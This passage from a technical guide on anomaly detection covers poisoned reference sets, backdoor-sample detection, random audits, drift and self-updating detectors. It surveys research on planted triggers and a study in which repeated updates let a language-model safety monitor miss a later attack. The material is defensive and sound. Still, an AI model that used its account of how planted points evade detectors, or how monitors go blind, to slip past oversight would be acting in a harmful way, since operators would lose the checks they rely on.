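The same limit applies to detectors trained on examples of corruption, which may reliably find only anomalies like those in their training data, as Li, Miller and colleagues (2022) observe in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*. The test list must be kept out of the reference set and away from anyone who can edit that set, since an attacker who knows the list can avoid what is on it.

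### Inspecting small isolated clusters

Planted points that reinforce one another must lie close together, which is another reason to look for small dense groups. One way to find these groups is to fit a mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of simple components. Li and colleagues choose the number of components by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes both poor fit and the number of parameters, and then test each component for corruption. Their method works without clean data or an estimate of ε.

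Only half of their method carries over to a reference set without labels. They call a component corrupted when the criterion improves after removing it or moving its points to another class, and an unlabeled set has no other class. They designed the method for attacks that lower overall accuracy, not for attacks on one chosen input. A component with a full covariance matrix also needs at least as many points as features, so one or two planted points in ten dimensions cannot form their own component.

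Scores based on neighbours can find smaller groups, but the size of the neighbourhood matters. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested several such scores on image–text pairs, some with planted triggers. The distance to the 16th neighbour was the most reliable as the planted share changed, and larger neighbourhoods helped when that share was high. Another score, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a point, had an AUROC of 0.0 when the planted share was 10 per cent, because it ranked every planted pair as more normal than every clean one. This is a good reason to inspect both ends of such a ranking.

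How well inspection works depends heavily on the kind of planted point. *RPP* (2026) compares defences against ten kinds of planted images. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in a network's internal features, found 97.8 per cent of the simplest kind but 9.3 per cent of the hardest, where it also wrongly flagged 26.7 per cent of the clean images. Another method, ASSET, found 92.1 per cent of that hardest kind but only 52.9 per cent of another, so it makes sense to run more than one method.

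In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found that points calculated to do the most damage to a classifier were easy to filter out, because nothing in the calculation kept them realistic. Ordinary examples with false labels did less damage in theory but were much harder to detect, so they did more harm once a filter was in place. In a reference set, genuine fault records filed as normal are a close equivalent of these mislabelled examples.

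Even a perfect list of small groups would not show which ones were planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing any labels. The resulting classifier tended to call anything with a hat a cat. Each picture was plausible on its own. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can mislead an ordinary classifier in the same way, even when no attacker has touched its training data. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate planted features from rare natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. The cluster at 6 raised the same difficulty for accidental outliers. Someone has to trace the group back to real events, and records that match no event are the most suspicious.

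### Random audits

A random audit is slow, but it requires no assumptions about where the outliers are. If a fraction ε of a large set are outliers, a random sample of *m* points will include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^*m*. A 95 per cent chance requires roughly *m* = 3/ε.

| Contamination share | Points to check | If the checker recognises only half the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
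| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,000 |

The last column matters because an auditor may examine a planted point without recognising it. If the planted records look ordinary even to an expert, no audit is large enough to find them. Checking the records against an independent source, such as a maintenance log or a second sensor, is usually better than examining the same numbers more closely.

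Audits are much better at detecting heavy contamination than a few well-placed points. In the worked example, checking about 190 of the 1,000 points gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 14 planted at 6. In ten dimensions, where one planted point is enough, it takes 950 checks to have the same chance of finding it. An audit of 300 points would miss it seven times out of ten, even though a clean result would correctly show that ε is probably below 1 per cent.

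Spreading the audit across sources makes better use of the same effort. With five sources, checking 59 points from each takes about 300 checks and gives at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting any source with 5 per cent of its records corrupted, provided the checker recognises them. If the audit finds a planted point, its origin is more informative than the estimate of ε. The operator should then set aside every record that shares the point's source, author or time of arrival until someone has accounted for it, and refit the model on the rest.

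## Updating the reference set after deployment

Even a clean reference set only describes normal inputs as they were when someone collected it. Machines wear, customers change their habits and engineers recalibrate sensors, so the inliers drift. An operator can freeze the reference set, which then becomes outdated, or let the detector add new inputs as they arrive. But new inputs come without labels, so a detector that updates itself has to select them using its own scores, and any outliers it mistakes for inliers enter the reference set.

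A stale reference set matters most at the low false-alarm rates that operators usually want. Suppose the standard deviation of the inliers in the worked example rises from 1 to 1.27 while the clean reference set and the threshold stay the same. A detector set for 10 per cent false alarms then gives about 19 per cent, nearly twice the target, while one set for 1 per cent gives about 4 per cent, four times the target.

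### How stale a frozen threshold becomes

Balachandran's *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures the harm from both freezing and updating the reference set. It covers 96 settings, each pairing a collection of inliers with a collection of outliers and using features from an image, text or document network. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest stored inliers. The near-doubling of false alarms mentioned at the start comes from this study. A threshold set on the networks' training data gave a false-alarm rate of 19.4 per cent instead of the intended 10, while one set on held-out inliers from the same source as the test stream gave 10.0 per cent.

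The main change was in how much each feature varied, so correcting the mean alone recovered none of the gap. Correcting both the mean and variance recovered about 75 per cent of it with their true values, but only 38 per cent with values estimated from the stream.

Balachandran attributes this gap to drift, but part of it probably has another cause. CIFAR-10's training and test photographs come from the same collection, so no time passed between them. A threshold set on the network's training images is too low, much like one set on the points used to fit a density. Using separate calibration inputs would remove that part of the error. The inliers also stayed the same throughout each stream, so the study doesn't show how any of its methods handle gradual change.

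### What happens when a detector updates itself

Some self-updating detectors add the most normal-looking new inputs to the reference set. Others keep a second bank of supposed outliers and raise the anomaly score of any input that resembles them. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. With CIFAR-100 photographs as inliers and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it reported a detection rate of 75 per cent on clearly different images, compared with 46 per cent for a nearest-neighbour detector. The bank also helped when the outliers changed from textures to scenes to house numbers during the test.

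Balachandran found the opposite when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts. When outliers made up 10 per cent of the stream or less, inliers came to make up more than 90 per cent of a bank of supposed outliers. The detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a drop of 0.114, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but 84 per cent of the repeat runs did worse with updates. The false-alarm rate also fell towards zero, so an operator who watched only false alarms might have thought the detector was improving.

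Balachandran's version adds a fixed share of every batch to the bank, chosen partly by resemblance to what the bank already holds. Yang and colleagues instead compare candidates with a fixed set of inliers and keep only the most unusual inputs seen so far, so a real outlier can later displace an inlier. Their bank should be less vulnerable, although they too found that a very large bank collected more inliers and detected outliers less well. They tested a stream with 1 per cent outliers, but they shuffled it and reported only the first ten batches, so their results don't cover rare bursts of outliers.

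Adding normal-looking inputs to the reference set did less damage in Balachandran's tests, with an average AUROC loss of 0.026. But it can also make the detector flag more and more inliers, which AUROC doesn't show. Suppose an operator replaces the whole reference set each month with the inputs the detector accepted, and resets the threshold to flag 1 per cent of them. The accepted inputs lack the most unusual 1 per cent of inliers, so the next detector flags 1.99 per cent of all inliers. After ten replacements it flags 10.5 per cent, even though the inliers have not changed.

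### Why mistakes accumulate

Let ρ be the share of the outlier bank that consists of inliers. Balachandran found that the expected share of mistakes among newly added points was close to a straight line:

$$q(\rho)=a+b\rho$$

Here *a* is the share of mistakes when the bank is clean, and *b* measures how strongly past mistakes raise new ones. Inliers in the bank make similar inliers look more like outliers, and the detector then adds those too. If a batch adds *m* points and brings the bank to *n* points, ρ changes on average by

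$$\frac{m}{n}\,\big(a+b\rho-\rho\big)$$

The change is zero when ρ = a/(1 − b). If *b* is below 1, ρ settles at that value, or at 1 if that value exceeds 1. If *b* is 1 or more, any positive *a* eventually fills the bank with mistakes.

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the share of outliers in the stream, π:

| Outlier share of the stream (π) | *a* | *b* | Predicted share of inliers in the bank |
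|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

In the fairly benign case, half the stream consists of outliers. When the outlier bank is clean, 2 per cent of the samples added to it are inliers. Once inliers make up 2 per cent of the bank, they make up 3.8 per cent of new additions. The bank's share of inliers keeps rising until it reaches 20 per cent, where it equals the share among new additions. Feedback has then multiplied the original error by ten, but most of the bank still consists of outliers.

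When only 1 per cent of the stream consists of outliers, the bank fills with inliers. Even with a clean bank, 94 per cent of additions are mistakes, and feedback raises this only to 97. The main cause is that the detector must add inputs from every batch. If it adds the seven most unusual inputs from each batch of 64, a batch without outliers contributes seven inliers. If one batch in 100 is made up entirely of outliers and the rest contain none, 99 per cent of the additions are inliers, however well the detector ranks its inputs. Self-reinforcement therefore describes the failure well at high outlier shares, but at low shares the detector fails mostly because it has to add something from every batch.

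Balachandran also pooled all the outlier shares and got an *a* of 0.048 and a *b* of 0.947. These values give an equilibrium of about 91 per cent, which he rounds up to complete failure. The separate values are more useful to an operator, who handles one stream rather than an average of four.

### Adding points only on frozen evidence

Balachandran's remedy compares each candidate with a frozen set of inliers, not with the bank. It converts the candidate's conformal p-value *p* into a measure of evidence that the candidate is an outlier, 0.1 × *p*^(−0.9), which averages at most 1 for inliers. It adds *k* points from a batch of 64 only if each has evidence of at least 640/*k*. Every added point must therefore have a p-value of about 0.6 per cent or less, which limits the inliers added by mistake to about 0.4 per batch on average, whatever the bank already contains. Allowing for an unlucky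 draw of the frozen set raises this limit to 0.62.

This rule does not have to add any inputs, which solves the problem at low outlier shares, but it is very strict. With 1,500 frozen inliers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives evidence of about 72, so at least nine inputs in a batch must look extreme before the rule adds any. If 1 per cent of the stream is scattered outliers, the bank will stay nearly empty.

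The share of inliers in the bank never exceeded 11.1 per cent in the 4,800 main runs, and false alarms averaged 5.6 per cent against a target of 10 per cent. However, splitting the false-alarm allowance between the bank and the ordinary score lowered the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points compared with using the ordinary score alone. Adding thousands of genuine inliers to the reference set changed AUROC by less than 0.005. On these features, the safest updating rule mainly prevented updates from doing harm, and a frozen reference set with a current threshold detected more out-of-distribution inputs.

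The guarantee depends on the frozen set being current and clean. In the tests, the set consisted of held-out inliers from the same source as the stream, which an operator with a two-year-old reference set doesn't have. Drift has its largest effect far out in the tails, where this rule operates. In the worked example, the increase in standard deviation to 1.27 raises the share of inliers that meet the limit from 0.6 to 3 per cent.

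Outliers in the frozen set have the opposite effect. If 90 of the 1,500 points come from a repeated fault and score above every inlier, more than nine in ten new examples of that fault will not qualify for the bank. Freezing also preserves any points planted beforehand.

A detector can also fail when its bank is clean. Balachandran simulated an attacker who moves each outlier part of the way towards its nearest frozen inlier. Moving the outliers halfway lowered the detection rate from 61.5 to 4.1 per cent, although the bank contained no inliers and false alarms stayed below target.

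### Correcting the threshold instead of cleaning the data

An operator who keeps the reference set frozen can still update the threshold from the stream. Balachandran's method for this removes no suspected outliers, unlike the trimming that Wang analysed. It instead lowers the share of the stream that the detector may flag. If outliers make up a share π of the stream and the false-alarm target is α, the detector flags the highest-scoring

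$$\alpha(1-\pi)$$

of all inputs. Inliers make up 1 − π of the stream, so even if every flagged input is an inlier, the false-alarm rate is at most α. With a target of 10 per cent and 5 per cent outliers, the detector flags the top 9.5 per cent.

The operator doesn't know π, the share of outliers in the stream, so the method estimates an upper limit for it from conformal p-values against the old reference set. Without drift, half of all inliers have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the share of the stream above 0.5 therefore gives roughly the share of inliers, provided few outliers have p-values that high. Drift that makes inliers look more unusual lowers the estimated share of inliers and raises the estimate of π, which makes the detector more cautious. The method also adds a margin for sampling error.

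In 1,695 tests where the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12 per cent, the new threshold's rate averaged 4.2 per cent and never exceeded 7.5 per cent. Its detection rate was a median of 67 per cent of the rate for a threshold set on known current inliers. With new random seeds, the median was 63 per cent.

The estimate of π can be too low if inliers become less varied or many outliers look ordinary, and unlabelled data can't reveal either problem. An operator can instead use an upper limit on π from an audit. Without the correction, flagging the top 10 per cent of the stream gives false alarms on at most 10.5 per cent of inliers when π is 5 per cent. An operator who can tolerate the extra half a percentage point could skip the estimate and would probably detect more outliers.

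The safety margins are a bigger obstacle at low false-alarm rates. With 95 per cent confidence for each margin and 5 per cent outliers, the method needs more than about 21,000 recent inputs before it flags anything at a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The proof also assumes that inputs arrive independently. Balachandran's correction for bursts of up to 100 inputs in a window of 4,000 raises the margin to about 40 percentage points, so a detector with a 10 per cent target would never raise an alarm. The uncorrected method worked on the bursty test streams, but its guarantee does not cover them.

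Any threshold that flags a fixed share of the stream also fails when outliers become too common. If half the inputs are faulty and the detector flags the top 10 per cent, it can catch at most a fifth of the faults.

### Drift and contamination can look identical

Better statistics cannot remove all of this loss. Suppose the old threshold flagged 10 per cent of inputs, and 14.5 per cent of the stream now scores above it. Two explanations fit equally well:

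- The stream contains no outliers, but the inliers have drifted and more of them score high.
- The inliers have not changed, but 5 per cent of the stream now consists of outliers whose scores have the same distribution as those of the inliers above the old threshold.

In the second case, 14.5 per cent of the stream is above the threshold, with 9.5 points from the unchanged inliers and 5 from the outliers. If the scores also have the same distribution in both cases, the two streams are identical, and no method can distinguish them without labels.

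To keep false alarms at 10 per cent in the case of drift, the detector can flag only 10 of the 14.5 per cent, or 69 per cent of the inputs above the old threshold. It must use the same rule in the case of contamination, where it will therefore catch at most 69 per cent of the outliers. In general, the limit on the detection rate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

| Outlier share of the stream (π) | Limit at a 10% false-alarm target | Limit at a 1% target |
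|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

A detector given the correct labels could keep to its false-alarm target in both cases and catch every outlier in the second.

The median of 67 per cent in Balachandran's tests is close to the 69 per cent limit, but this doesn't show that his method is nearly optimal. The limit applies to outliers that look exactly like unusual inliers, and most of the test outliers were easier to recognise. As Balachandran notes, a better method could detect more of these easier outliers.

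The limit does not apply if the operator can rule out the drift in question. In the worked example, a cluster at 6 cannot come from a modest increase in the inliers' spread. It could still be a new operating state, so an operator who allows for any kind of drift can't treat even this cluster as a fault without labels. A physical limit on the process can settle whether the cluster is a fault, as it did for contamination in the original reference set.

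The meaning of inputs can change while their distribution stays the same. For example, a temperature that was safe with an old component might be dangerous with its replacement. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) considers such cases, and every label-free measure in the study showed exactly zero change.

### What other studies of updating found

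The largest comparison on real time series also favours detectors that stay fixed after an initial fit. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo et al., 2026) used 180 series, whose initial data could contain anomalies, to compare 19 fixed detectors with 10 that keep updating. The fixed detectors scored 64 per cent higher on average, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards finding anomalies with few false alarms. With half the initial data, they still led by 47 per cent. The lead narrowed on series with clear drift but did not reverse.

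The two groups contained different detectors, so this does not prove that updating itself is harmful. Many of the updating detectors detect isolated unusual points, while many real anomalies last for a stretch of time. On series with only isolated anomalies, Parrino and colleagues found no significant difference between the best four detectors in each group. The result suggests choosing a detector that suits the anomalies before adding an updating rule.

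Contaminated memories can also recover. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) started an image classifier with a memory in which every stored example was in the wrong class. As new images arrived, the share in the correct class rose to 66 per cent with one network and 73 per cent with another. This fits Balachandran's equation, in which the final share of mistakes doesn't depend on the starting share when *b* is below 1. However, this task is easier than updating a bank of outliers, because every new image belongs somewhere in the memory, while a batch may contain no outliers.

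Other methods use unlabelled deployment data to train a new detector. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) applies the median-gradient filter described earlier and bounds the share of inliers that an ideal version would wrongly discard. The bound includes a term, π/(1 − π), that does not shrink with more data and equals 5.3 per cent when π is 5 per cent. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to put all the unlabelled inputs into one extra class. The inliers among them resemble the labelled inliers but are assigned a different class, so their training error stays higher than that of the outliers, and a clustering step can separate the two groups.

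Both methods assume that the inliers in the new data follow the same distribution as the old labelled ones. A drifted inlier resembles the old inliers less, so it could easily be mistaken for an outlier. *TINS* (2026) learns descriptions of outliers during use and keeps those descriptions away from the region of known inliers. This protects familiar inliers, but it relies on an up-to-date description of that region.

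### How labels help

Labelling a few inputs can often distinguish contamination from drift when unlabelled data cannot. In the example with 14.5 per cent of the stream above the old threshold, about a third of the inputs above it are outliers if the cause is contamination, and none are if it is drift. If eight of these inputs are checked at random and all are inliers, contamination of that size would have produced this result only about 3 per cent of the time.

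*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) asks people to label every flagged input and a random 20 per cent of the rest. It counts each missed outlier in the random sample five times to account for the 80 per cent that nobody labelled. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) used similar labels to adjust the threshold, and *ASAT* also uses them to retrain the scoring function. In tests where the kind of outlier stayed the same, *ASAT* kept the share of missed outliers below 5 per cent. The share temporarily rose above 5 per cent when harder outliers replaced easier ones.

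ASAT controls missed outliers instead of false alarms, and it flags everything until it has enough labelled outliers. It keeps its original set of inliers, so it adapts to new outliers but not to inlier drift. Labelling a fifth of unflagged inputs would be expensive for most operators, since a system with 10,000 inputs a day would need about 2,000 extra labels.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, study classifiers that block unsafe language-model conversations. They use labels only after a drift alarm, when they train a small correction to the classifier on fresh labels. The operator adopts the correction only if it performs well enough on separate labelled cases. A correction passed this test within the label budget in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, with a median of 600 labels. With as many labels as the data could supply, the number of successes rose to 87.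 If no correction passes, the fallback is to retrain the classifier itself, which they tried in only one episode.

Their longer tests show that repeated updates can together make the drift monitor less sensitive, even when each update passes its own test. After each accepted correction, the monitor treated the latest kind of attack as part of normal traffic. In two of five sequences, a later attack then raised no alarm, so nobody collected labels or checked for harm.

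### An update procedure

The operator should freeze the original reference set and store new inputs separately, where they can't affect the detector. The operator should update the threshold first, because reviewers already label the alarms. Suppose 10,000 mostly normal inputs arrive and drift has raised false alarms from about 100 to 425. The operator can raise the threshold until only 100 of the 425 false alarms score above it, which restores a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent without extra labels. If false alarms have become unusually rare, the operator has to lower the threshold for a while and review more inputs.

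If a higher threshold would miss known faults, the operator needs to update the reference set instead. The operator chooses new inputs at random, before looking at their scores, and has someone label them. Random choice keeps the tails of the distribution in proportion. Choosing the most uncertain inputs may not save effort. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) found that it did no better than random choice when operators corrected a stored feature bank.

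Labelling 1 per cent of 10,000 daily inputs gives about 1,000 new points in ten days. If 5 per cent of the inputs are outliers and reviewers recognise nine in ten, about five outliers will remain among the 1,000. That is too few to hide the cluster at 6 in the worked example, but in ten dimensions even one could hide a similar fault. The new points therefore need the same checks for small groups and suspicious sources as the original set. The update can also include reviewed alarms, but each point from the 1 per cent sample of unflagged inputs must then have 100 times the weight of a reviewed alarm, or unusual inliers will dominate the new estimate.

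The operator then fits a candidate detector, sets its threshold on separate labelled inliers and tests it on the private list of known faults. The operator should compare its results with those of both the original detector and the version it would replace. If each update is allowed to lose 5 percentage points of detection relative to the one before, four updates could all pass and together lose 20 points.

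Before switching, the operator can run the old and new detectors side by side for a few days and start by inspecting the inputs that the old one flags and the new one accepts. Most of these may result from genuine drift, but they will also include examples of any fault that has entered the new reference set.
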